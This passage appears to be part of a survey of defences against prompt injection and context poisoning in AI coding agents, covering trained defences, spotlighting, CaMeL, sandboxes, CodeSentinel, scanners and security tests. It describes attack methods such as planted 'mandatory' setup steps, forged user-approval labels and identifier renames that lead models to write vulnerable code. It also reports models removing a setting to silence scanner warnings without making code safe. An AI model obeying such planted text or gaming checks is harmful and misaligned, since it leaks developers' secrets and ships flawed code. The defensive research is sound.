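Here π is the model in training, π₀ is a frozen copy of the original, β controls the strength of the preference, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). At the start, both ratios are 1 and the loss is about 0.69. With β = 1, if training doubles the probability of the good answer and halves the probability of the bad one, the loss falls to about 0.22.

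SecAlign reduced the success rate to 0% for simple attacks and to below 10% for most optimised attacks. The attackers had full access to the model, so this result is stronger evidence than a test with a fixed list of prompts.

But neither StruQ nor SecAlign trains the model to choose safe code over vulnerable code. In the question-search project, a parameterised query and an unsafe one both answer the genuine request, so SecAlign's training data doesn't label one good and the other bad. *Meta-SecAlign* (2025), a later version for agents, uses the model's own answer to the clean input as the good answer. If that input contained a flawed function and the model copied the flaw, training would reward the copy. This fits Gong and colleagues' finding that Meta-SecAlign-70B resisted orders to abandon its task much better than orders to complete it with an error.

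### Marking untrusted text

Spotlighting, which needs no training, alters the untrusted text and tells the model how to recognise it and not to obey it. *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting* (Hines, Lopez and colleagues, Microsoft, March 2024) tests three forms on documents containing an instruction to reply with a single keyword. The rates below are for GPT-3.5-Turbo when the user asked for a summary.

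| Form | Change to the untrusted text | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Delimiting | Special symbols before and after it | About 30%, half the undefended rate |
| Datamarking | A special character in place of every space | 3.1% |
| Encoding | Conversion to a format such as base64 | 0.0% |

Encoding the text worked best. GPT-4 handled encoded text well, but GPT-3.5-Turbo made more mistakes on its assigned tasks when it had to decode it. An attacker who learns which symbols the tool uses as delimiters can insert fake ones.

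Hines and colleagues say datamarking may be ineffective for some types of text, including code, and suggest encoding instead. Changing the spaces in code can change what it does. In Python, for example, the spaces at the start of a line determine which block it belongs to.

Google later tried a version of spotlighting that inserts a marker every eight characters in emails. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) concludes that spotlighting works mainly by breaking up the words that trigger the model, with little loss of quality in summaries. The markers would cause more trouble in code, because they would split names like `search_query` that the coding tool has to reproduce exactly.

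### Attacks designed for the defence

Most of these results come from attacks that were not designed to beat the defence being tested. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, October 2025) tested twelve defences against attackers who adapt. Its automated attacks propose texts, score their effect on the defended model, keep the best candidates and try again. More than 500 people also attacked the defences in an online competition.

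The researchers ran several tests on AgentDojo, a benchmark of agents that use tools such as email and calendars. Against spotlighting, the success rate rose from as low as 1% with the benchmark's fixed attacks to above 95% with the adaptive search. Against Meta-SecAlign, it rose from 2% to 96%. An attack on StruQ that tried to make the model print a fixed phrase succeeded in every case they tried. The twelve defences they tested did not include the instruction hierarchy or the original SecAlign, but *May I have your Attention?* (2025) reports breaking defences of SecAlign's type with attacks tailored to the model's architecture.

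One successful injected text presented the attacker's task as a step the agent had to complete before doing what the user wanted. AIShellJack used the same trick with its "mandatory" heading, as did the AGENTS.md file with instructions to install a package. Reminding the model of the user's request doesn't help much when the planted step is presented as necessary for that request.

Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers feedback and ample computing power. Someone who plants a comment in a library gets no feedback from the victim's computer, but can test the comment privately first, as the attacker in XOXO does with renames. The success rates of adaptive attacks are therefore a reasonable guide to what a determined attacker could achieve, but they overstate the success of the crude injections that most strangers would write. None of the AgentDojo tests involved a coding agent reading poisoned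 source files.

### Fixing the plan before the model reads the files

Debenedetti and colleagues avoid relying on the model's obedience in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), which introduced CaMeL. As *CaMeLoT* (2026), an extension of it, explains, CaMeL divides the work between two models. For the question-search function, the steps would be:

1. A planning model sees only the developer's request. It writes a short program in restricted Python that reads the helper file, obtains a search function and saves it.
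2. An interpreter runs the program. It gives the helper file to a second, quarantined model, which cannot direct the planner or call tools.
3. The interpreter stores the second model's answer with tags that record where the information came from and who may read it.
4. Before each tool call, a policy checks the tool, its arguments and their tags, then allows or denies the call.

A comment in the helper file with an instruction to run a script reaches only the quarantined model, so it can't add a step to the plan. The tags help when an attacker can't change the plan but might still change a value in it, such as the address to which the agent sends a report. The policy can block the agent from sending private data to an address that came from an untrusted file.

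Nasr and colleagues did not test CaMeL. Cleverly worded injections should weaken it less than they weaken defences that rely on a model's training, because the interpreter enforces the plan and the policies whatever the quarantined model writes. CaMeL still needs correct policies and a planner with enough information to write a useful plan.

That is difficult in software projects because an agent asked to fix a bug doesn't know which files matter until it has read some, and its next step often depends on an error message. In the 0DIN demonstration, the planner could not have known the setup command before something read the setup notes. A plan could take the command from the notes, and the command's tag would then show that it came from the repository. A policy could require the agent to stop there and ask the developer. This would have interrupted the attack, but the developer would get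 the same question about every genuine setup command.

### Limits on the agent's authority

An operating system can enforce limits that apply whatever the model outputs. A sandbox restricts the files and programs that the agent's commands can reach. A network rule can allow connections to a few named servers and block the rest. A restricted credential might let the agent read one repository for an hour but not change it or open any other. If a planted instruction leads the agent to look for cloud passwords, the agent won't find them in a sandbox that doesn't contain them, and a network rule can stop it from sending out any other secret.

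These limits fail when the agent needs the same channel the attacker wants. In Comment and Control, Copilot sent stolen secrets to GitHub, which its firewall had to allow. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) describes the same problem with email. If a sandbox permits email, an injected prompt can leak data in a plausible message, and only a check on the data's origin would distinguish that message from a legitimate one.

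Permissions that are harmless separately can also be harmful together. For example, an agent allowed to read a settings file and notify developers can leak the settings by doing both. To prevent this, CompGuard, described in *Compositional Exploits in Autonomous Coding Agents* (2026), gives the agent temporary permission for one skill at a time. It also tracks secret values between steps so that the agent can't read one with the first skill and send it out with the next.

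A coding tool also needs a rule for who can grant permission. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) treats the developer's request, the configured system prompt and the developer's private settings as trusted, and all repository files, project configuration and command output as untrusted. Because the model reads both kinds of text, the surrounding software treats each tool call as untrusted and checks it against permissions stored outside the conversation. Text in a README saying that the developer has already approved a command therefore has no effect on those permissions.

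*The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026) reports that coding agents typically ask the user for approval before they run terminal commands, open files outside the workspace or delete files. The survey found little research on how well these checks work. AIShellJack's success rates were measured in editors with automatic approval, so they can't show how many attacks a developer would have caught. Approval prompts are most useful when the command looks wrong, but the command in the 0DIN demonstration looked routine.

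### What the laboratories measured

AI companies report injection tests in system cards, the documents that accompany new models. Several of Anthropic's results concern coding. VentureBeat reports that in February 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment without extra safeguards. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. After 200 attempts, the success rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

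The agency Digital Applied (2026) cites a 0.41% success rate for adaptive attacks on Claude Fable 5, released in June, in coding tasks, compared with 2.09% for Opus 4.8. Each scenario allowed 200 attempts. Opus 4.8 has a higher rate than the older Opus 4.6, so the tests had probably become harder, and these figures aren't comparable with those for Opus 4.6.

It also matters what the 0.41% counts. If it is the share of scenarios in which any attempt succeeded, Fable 5 was very hard to attack. If it is the share of individual attempts, and attempts are independent, an attacker with 200 tries would succeed at least once with a probability of

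1 − 0.9959²⁰⁰ ≈ 56%

Broader tests also show improvement. In June, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5, the sister model of Fable 5, had the best result so far on a prompt injection benchmark from the security company Gray Swan. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that attacks on the later Opus 5 in a Gray Swan test succeeded in 2.0% of cases after 15 attempts, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. No attack on Opus 5 succeeded in any of 129 browser scenarios.

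Anthropic has since released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, whose system card has a section on prompt injection in agents (see Mowshowitz's 2026 review, *Fable and Mythos 5.2*). The older rates can't be used as estimates for those models or for the current models from OpenAI and Google.

A low injection rate is also weak evidence that a model won't write insecure code. Anthropic's listed agent tests for Opus 5 cover malicious use of coding and computer-use agents, influence operations and resistance to prompt injection. The list doesn't mention a test that counts insecure code written from poisoned context, although the injection tests could include one. The "secure and defensive coding" part of Anthropic's *System Card* for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) measures how often the safeguards wrongly block defensive work, not whether the model's own code is secure.

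*Claude Code with Fable 5.2 scores 36.9% SecPass and 64.8% FuncPass*, by the security company Endor Labs, measures how often the generated code is secure (SecPass) and how often it works (FuncPass) when there is no attack. If both rates cover the same tasks, at least 43% of the working solutions failed the security test. Fable 5.2 did no better on security than Fable 5.1. A model can therefore resist planted instructions and still write a lot of vulnerable code.

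### The defences applied to the cases

The entries below are inferences from how each defence works, not test results.

| Planted content | Ranking or marking instructions | Fixed plan and tracked data | Sandbox and narrow permissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order to run a command | Helps until an attacker adapts the wording | Blocks the added step | Limit the damage |
| Setup step with a hidden effect | Little help, because the user asked for the setup | Can stop the command and ask | Limit the damage |
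| Order to write insecure code | Helps less if it reads like ordinary advice | Protects the plan but not the function's contents | Do not stop the flaw |
| Meaningless string | Unknown | Protects the plan but not the function's contents | Do not stop the flaw |
| Renamed variable or flawed example | No help | Protects the plan but not the function's contents | Do not stop the flaw |

The last column changes halfway down because a coding agent has permission to write code. When it saves a vulnerable search function at the developer's request, it is editing a file it is allowed to edit, so no sandbox rule blocks it. The flaw does its damage later, on the website's server, outside the agent's sandbox. A sandbox can help against malicious code that runs during the session. If the agent tests a function like the one Unit 42's assistant wrote, a network rule could stop the function from contacting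 the attacker's server.

*Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (2026) studies how agents copy flawed code, such as the unsafe user lookup, when there is no attacker. The researchers gave agents versions of a repository that differed only in how secure the related code was, and compared the security of the code the agents wrote. They point out that someone who plants vulnerable code would exploit the same mechanism. A developer can't solve this by telling the model to ignore existing code, because the new function has to fit the project.

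A sandbox limits the GitSpawn flaws, which run before the model decides anything, only if Git runs inside it too.

### When generated code inherits the taint

Strict data-flow tracking could in principle catch attacks that the other defences miss. It treats data from an untrusted source as "tainted", along with anything computed from that data. If the quarantined model reads the tainted helper file and then writes the search function, the function is tainted too. This holds whether the attack is a comment, a meaningless string, a new variable name or a flawed example, because the tracker doesn't have to detect the attack.

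The objection is that it would mark nearly everything. Suppose the developer wrote 90% of the files in a project, and the tool picks 20 at random for each request. The chance that all 20 are the developer's own is

0.9²⁰ ≈ 12%

so 88% of the generated code would be tainted even in a project that is mostly the developer's work. Under the boundary in *Authority Is Not a String*, which treats every repository file as untrusted, the share would be close to 100%. A warning on every function gives a reviewer no reason to look harder at one than another.

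How much the taint would hinder the agent depends on what the policy forbids. If tainted code can't enter the project, the agent can hardly do any work. If it can enter but the agent can't run it, the agent can't test its own changes. If the developer has to approve each change, the tool returns to L2, where a person reviews every batch of edits. Tracking can also be slow. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* reports substantial delays for methods that track individual variables or run the model several times.

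Finer tracking reduces the problem for secrets. CompGuard tracks each setting separately because marking whole files as secret produced false alarms in 10% of cases. A settings file can contain both a private key and a harmless port number. Tracking works for secrets because a secret is a particular string that software can follow and remove. The influence of a variable name is much harder to follow. For example, GPT 4.1 wrote a weaker check of web addresses after a rename elsewhere in the prompt, and no part of the new name needed to appear in the check.

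A tool could instead label each line by its author and trust lines written by the developer's colleagues. It would then mark much less code as tainted, but the attacker in XOXO is a colleague with permission to change the project, so the tool would treat the poisoned rename as trusted.

The objection therefore holds against blocking, but it is weaker against a policy that lets the agent write and test tainted code in a sandbox and keeps that code out of the finished product until a reviewer or a security test clears it. The survey calls for principled rules of this kind for relaxing security labels. The decision then depends on the quality of the review, and the tags can help by listing the files the model read.

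## Defences that clean the code context or check the generated code

A sandbox can't stop a coding tool from saving a vulnerable function, so developers need other defences. They can remove poisoned text before the model reads it, or check the code the model writes.

### How CodeSentinel cleans the context

CodeSentinel, which Cheng and colleagues published in June 2026, cleans untrusted code before it reaches the model. It parses the code into a syntax tree, which divides a file into labelled parts such as functions, comments and identifiers. It then picks out the parts an attacker could use to influence the model with little or no effect on the program: comments, text strings, identifiers and decoy blocks.

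Each of these parts goes through up to three checks, starting with the cheapest:

1. A pattern check flags explicit instructions, such as a phrase telling the model to disregard its orders. It also flags invisible characters, unusually long strings and decoy blocks.
2. A statistical check uses a small local model to estimate how probable each token is, given the text before it. A run of very improbable tokens suggests an optimised string. CodeSentinel scores every part separately, because a 12-token string barely affects the average for a whole file.
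3. A replacement check swaps the part for something neutral and measures how far the local model's prediction moves.

CodeSentinel removes or replaces whatever a check flags, but only in the copy that the model receives. The project's files stay as they were.

The pattern and statistical checks will usually miss a renamed variable. `RAW_QUERIES` gives no order, and a programmer might well choose it. Only its effect on the model distinguishes it from a harmless name, so CodeSentinel has to measure that effect. The replacement check does this with the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

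JSD(P, Q) = ½ Σ P log(P/M) + ½ Σ Q log(Q/M), where M = (P + Q)/2

P is the local model's probability distribution for the next token with the original name, and Q is the distribution with the replacement. The score is 0 if P and Q are identical and can't exceed log 2, about 0.69.

In an example with invented numbers, the next token starts either a parameterised query or an unsafe one. The local model assigns the safe start a probability of 10% with the attacker's name in the file and 80% with a neutral name, which gives a score of about 0.28. If the neutral name raised the probability only to 12%, the score would be about 0.0005, and CodeSentinel would leave the attacker's name unchanged.

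The check probably has two weaknesses. It compares predictions only at the point where the model starts writing, but the vulnerable and safe versions of the function GPT 4.1 wrote to check web addresses differed several lines in. It also relies on a local model with at most a few billion parameters, and an attacker who has searched for a name that misleads GPT 4.1 has no reason to pick one that also misleads the smaller model.

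### How well CodeSentinel works

Cheng and colleagues tested CodeSentinel on six families of attack. They report F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged parts that were poisoned) with recall (the share of poisoned parts that it flagged):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If 80% of CodeSentinel's flags are correct and it finds 80% of the poisoned parts, F1 is 0.80. The last column shows the score when the team set the detection thresholds without any examples of that attack.

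| Attack | Planted content | F1 | F1 on an unfamiliar attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| INSEC | Optimised string | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| ShadowCode | Optimised string | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| XOXO | Renamed identifiers | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| Flashboom | Decoy code that misleads model reviewers | 0.79 | 0.87 |
| ITGen | Renamed identifiers | 0.77 | 0.63 |
| CoTDeceptor | Disguised code that misleads model reviewers | 0.66 | 0.66 |
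| Average | | 0.80 | 0.76 |

The best competing defence, CodeGarrison, averaged 0.70, although it did better on Flashboom. Without prior examples, CodeSentinel's scores held up for optimised strings but fell by 0.13 to 0.14 for renamed identifiers. Those lower scores are the better guide to how it would perform against a new renaming attack.

Cleaning the context reduced the attack success rate by roughly two-thirds or more on three commercial models:

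| Model | Before cleaning | After cleaning |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 27.11% | 7.72% |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-mini | 18.32% | 5.81% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-lite | 24.14% | 8.28% |

Because these rates pool all six attacks, they don't show how often a rename still leads to vulnerable code.

Cleaning also affects unpoisoned code. The cleaned code still compiled, but the share of correct solutions on MBPP, a set of short programming tasks, fell by 6.23 points to 89.88%. On RepoBench, which tests code completion in larger projects, exact matches fell from 100% to 67.33%. Completions are very unlikely to match a programmer's own code every time, so these figures probably compare results with and without cleaning. If so, cleaning changed about one harmless sample in three. Another measure of similarity fell by only 5.95 points, so most changes were small. Even a small change can break code, because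 a completion that uses a substituted name won't run in the real project unless the tool translates the name back.

Štorek and colleagues considered a broader version of this defence, which would remove descriptive names from all code in the context. They warn that this could significantly reduce output quality, because models rely on names to interpret a program. CodeSentinel limits the loss by replacing only the names it flags.

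An attacker who knows how CodeSentinel works can weaken it. To save time, it runs the replacement check on a limited number of parts, chosen by how much their probability depends on the surrounding code. When the team added 20 harmless parts that competed for those places, the detection score fell from 0.82 to 0.74. Adjusting the surrounding code to make the poisoned part less conspicuous lowered it to 0.66. Planting several copies of the same trigger lowered it to 0.62, because replacing one copy changes little while the others remain. (The paper calls this score F1 in its text and AUROC, a different measure, in its table.)

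### Repairing flawed examples

CodeSentinel does not check for working functions that contain a vulnerability, such as the unsafe user lookup. CodeGuarder's security advice only partly protects against such code. A project's developers can instead fix the function.

*Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* suggests that these defences are worth the effort. In 20 pairs of tasks from real C and C++ projects, agents wrote secure code 35.4 percentage points less often when similar code in the project was insecure than when it was secure. The agents ran recent models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, so copying insecure code is not confined to older or smaller models. A warning to be careful with existing code reduced the copying but did not stop it.

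The effect was much smaller when agents wrote a separate web application beside existing ones that they didn't need for the task. When the existing applications were insecure, the share of new applications that were both correct and secure was 3.4 percentage points lower than when there were no existing applications. A team with limited time should therefore start with the functions that new code is likely to imitate.

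### The Oxford screening test

Poisoned text that gets past the cleaning can still cause a flaw in the generated code, which a tool can then screen for. Munir and colleagues tested Bandit, taint analysis, Phi-3 as a judge, and all three together on the vulnerable completions from their Oxford experiment, pooled across all ten models.

This test is partly circular because the three screens are among the five detectors used to label completions as vulnerable. A screen's false alarm could therefore cause a safe completion to be labelled vulnerable and then be counted as a correct detection.

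To correct for this, the team rescored each screen, using only the other detectors to decide which completions were vulnerable. The table also shows how many of 1,000 vulnerable completions would pass each screen.

| Screen | Caught, all five detectors | Pass per 1,000 | Caught, corrected | Pass per 1,000, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bandit | 21.4% | 786 | 20.7% | 793 |
| Taint analysis | 32.1% | 679 | 31.4% | 686 |
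| Phi-3 as judge | 71.0% | 290 | 67.9% | 321 |
| All three | 78.4% | 216 | 74.5% | 255 |

Even with all three screens, between a fifth and a quarter of the flawed completions pass. The correction changes little, but for the combined screen it leaves only the hand-written patterns and the password detector to identify vulnerable completions. A flaw that all five detectors miss is still not counted, so the true number that pass could be higher.

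Adding more screens also helps less than the separate figures suggest. If the three missed completions independently, the number passing all of them would be

1,000 × 0.786 × 0.679 × 0.290 ≈ 155

The actual number is 216, so they tend to miss the same completions. Running Bandit and taint analysis alongside Phi-3 catches only 74 more per 1,000 than Phi-3 alone.

### Scanners on working programs

The Oxford comments were requests for well-known insecure methods, which scanners are designed to find. Scanners can perform much worse on ordinary generated code. Lunghi, Djire and colleagues (2026), in *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation*, ran the scanners Bandit and Semgrep on Python programs written by three models. On the SecEvalPlus benchmark, 62.0% to 87.3% of the working programs failed a security test, but the scanners flagged only 4.2% to 5.6% of these insecure programs.

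Scanners flagged more on BaxBench, a benchmark of web applications, but the applications they flagged were no more likely to be vulnerable than working applications overall. The benchmark's attacks succeeded on 38.6% of the working applications by DeepSeek-V4.1-flash that a scanner flagged, compared with 41.0% of all the model's working applications.

Scanners can also get the overall share of secure programs roughly right while misjudging individual programs. *Persistent Human Feedback, LLMs, and Static Analyzers for Secure Code Generation* (Firouzi and Ghafari, 2026) compared Semgrep and CodeQL with human-checked verdicts on 1,080 samples of generated code. People judged 61% of the samples secure and Semgrep judged 60% secure, but only 65% of Semgrep's reports and 61% of CodeQL's matched the human verdict.

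A tool can send a scanner's warnings back to the model and prompt it to revise the code. With DeepSeek-V4.1-flash, one of Lunghi and colleagues' methods raised the share of programs that both worked and were secure from 52.5% to 64.4%, on a benchmark selected to suit scanners. Neither of the other two models gained significantly. Across the methods that used a scanner on this benchmark, the share of working programs without warnings rose significantly in all 12 comparisons, but security improved significantly in only two. The models often avoided the warning without making the program safe.

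The models also followed warnings that were wrong for the task. In BaxBench, the server has to accept connections from other machines, but Semgrep warns against the setting that allows this. The models removed the setting in 79 of 83 cases, which made the application unreachable, even though their prompt gave the task priority over the warning.

### Missing checks

Scanners have particular trouble with the kind of flaw that XOXO produces. In the HTTP header case, for example, a rename led GPT 4.1 to leave out its check for line breaks. Simplified, the two answers were:

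```python
# Safe: refuses text that contains a line break
if "\r" in content or "\n" in content:
    return header
header[name] = content

# Vulnerable: the check is missing
header[name] = content
```

The last line is the same in both versions and correct in most programs, so a scanner that searches for dangerous patterns has nothing to match in the vulnerable version. To report the missing check, the scanner would have to establish that `content` comes from a visitor, that a line break would be dangerous in this position and that no other part of the program removes line breaks. In this task, the only evidence that the text came from user requests was in the written description.

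Taint analysis can supply some of this knowledge, but it depends on lists of data sources and dangerous operations, and a function that receives its text as a parameter may contain no listed source. The weak web address check is even harder to detect because the check exists but its rule is wrong, so a scanner would need to know which addresses the developer meant to allow.

A scanner can do better if a team writes rules for its own project, such as one requiring every value to pass through an approved function before it enters a header. The scanner then looks for missing calls to that function, but the team still has to anticipate the danger first.

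### Models as reviewers

A model can read the task description as well as the code, so it may notice a missing check that a scanner can't recognise. *Broken by Default* (2026) used a mathematical solver to prove that certain generated programs were vulnerable. The scanner CodeQL found none of the 90 flaws. When asked to review 89 of the programs for security, the models that had written them recognised 70 as vulnerable.

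*Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* reports a similar result for newer agents. When asked to review their own flawed code, they identified the vulnerability in 69.9% of cases on average. A separate review is therefore useful even when the same model wrote the code.

Neither figure measures how often the models would flag safe code. Every program in these reviews was vulnerable, so a reviewer that flagged everything would score 100%. The quality of products also varies. Amro and Alalfi (2025) found in *GitHub's Copilot Code Review* that Copilot's review feature frequently missed SQL injection and cross-site scripting, and mostly commented on style and typos.

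*Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites earlier research in which coding agents filtered out most of the scanners' false alarms but risked dismissing real vulnerabilities too. Attackers can also target the model that reviews the code, as Flashboom and CoTDeceptor do. If a model reviews the new search function together with the poisoned helper file, a comment in that file could mislead the reviewer just as it misled the model that wrote the function.

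### Security tests

A security test runs the program and attacks it. For the question-search function, a test could submit a search term containing SQL and check that the function returns no extra data. The test works equally well whether the model wrote the flaw because of a planted comment, a meaningless string, a rename or a flawed example. It can also reveal a missing check, because it shows how the program behaves without one.

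In *Last Secure Code Benchmark*, Wu, Ge and colleagues (2026) built 450 programming tasks from 150 real vulnerabilities. For each vulnerability, a functional test had to pass on both the vulnerable and the repaired code, and a security test had to pass only on the repaired code. The team also pasted the text of each repair into the vulnerable code as comments and confirmed that the security test still failed. They did this because some earlier tests had inspected the source text, so a program could pass them by including the right comment.

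Six leading agents then did the tasks, with no attacker and no mention of security in the instructions. Between 73.6% and 91.3% of their solutions worked. The best agent, running Claude Fable 5, produced code that was both working and secure in 25.1% of tasks. Many vulnerable programs would therefore have passed ordinary functional tests.

A team that wants to use such tests before a merge has to guess which attacks to test a new function against, whereas the benchmark's designers started from a known vulnerability. A failed security test proves that a weakness exists, but a pass rules out only the attacks that the test includes. A test would miss the backdoors in SWExploit, for example, unless it used the input that the attacker had chosen to trigger them.

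Wu, Ge and colleagues also found that agents almost never prevented weaknesses that depended on a policy the instructions didn't state, such as who may read a particular record. Someone has to write such a rule down before it can be tested. Having the agent write the tests is also risky, because a model that didn't guard against a danger in the function may not test for it either.

### Human review

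People can judge whether code fits the developer's intentions, but they don't always agree on what is secure. Lunghi and colleagues asked two software engineers, with seven and eight years of experience, to label the same 50 generated programs. They gave the same label to only 33. One considered 30 programs secure and the other 17, mostly because the second was stricter.

Reviewers may also look less carefully at generated code. *Securing AI-Generated Code* (2026) cites research by Ji and colleagues, who found that developers trust such code too much, skip critical review and rate it as more secure than human-written code despite evidence to the contrary. The volume of generated code is also growing. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* cites Google's report that agents generate 75% of the company's new code, and describes developers reviewing a falling share of agents'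 changes.

Štorek and colleagues consider it unreasonable to ask developers to approve the context of every request, and suggest research into flagging the riskier prompts. Teams can already do a simple version of this for generated code by reserving their closest reviews for functions that handle logins, file names, database queries or other untrusted input. Missing checks are easier to notice if reviewers list the checks each function needs before they read it.

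### Provenance logs and separate processing by origin

A provenance log records which files and lines entered the context for each answer. Investigators can use it to rerun a request with its original context and to find other functions that a model wrote after reading the same poisoned file, but it can't prevent a flaw. Štorek and colleagues call such logs promising but warn about the cost of storing them, and add that investigators may not be able to repeat an answer after a company has withdrawn the model.

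The survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) describes a shift from recording what agents do to controlling what may influence them. Tracing a value's origin can show that an address in a command was copied from an untrusted file, but it can miss cases where the model misinterprets what it read, such as those XOXO causes.

A tool can at least record the speaker of each message separately from its text. *Compaction Laundering* (Dabirsiaghi, 2026) examined how nine coding agents summarise long conversations. Five of them, including OpenHands and Cline, first turn the conversation into plain text, with a label before each message naming the speaker. An attacker can put a forged user label in a file, followed by a false statement that the user has approved certain commands. The summaries attributed this statement to the user in 87% to 100% of cases. The other four agents, including Codex and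 Gemini CLI, store the speaker in a separate field that text in a file can't alter, and the same attack never worked on them.

For the five vulnerable agents, Dabirsiaghi tested a program that compares each claim attributed to the user with the user's actual messages. It caught 77% of the forgeries and wrongly relabelled 2% of legitimate content. Telling the model to beware of injections stopped only 13% to 25%.

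This protects the boundary between the user and everything else, which matters most for planted instructions. It doesn't help with a renamed variable, because nobody has misattributed the file. Štorek and colleagues discuss a stronger approach, processing code from each source independently and assessing its influence on the answer. They conclude that researchers don't yet understand how language models work internally well enough to do this. Independent processing would also be awkward for ordinary programming, since a new function often has to combine code from several authors.

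### Commands that have already run

Scanners, tests and reviewers can stop a vulnerable function before a merge because it does no damage until someone runs it. But these checks come too late to stop a command that an agent runs while working on the code. Suppose an agent reads a planted instruction, runs a script that sends the developer's cloud password to a stranger, and then submits a correct bug fix. Every check correctly approves the fix because the code contains no flaw, and rejecting it would not reverse the leak.

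Dabirsiaghi demonstrated the first part of this sequence in the coding agent pi, which runs commands without asking for permission. After a forged approval entered the summary, the agent ran the attacker's script in about half of the attempts. It never ran the script in matching sessions without the forgery. The script ran with the user's permissions. Such an attack may leave nothing malicious in the project for a later check to find.

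A control can stop the script at 10:01 only if it acts before the command starts. CodeSentinel could do this by removing the planted instruction before the agent reads it. If CodeSentinel misses the instruction, the software that carries out the agent's requests can still block the command, as *Authority Is Not a String* proposes.
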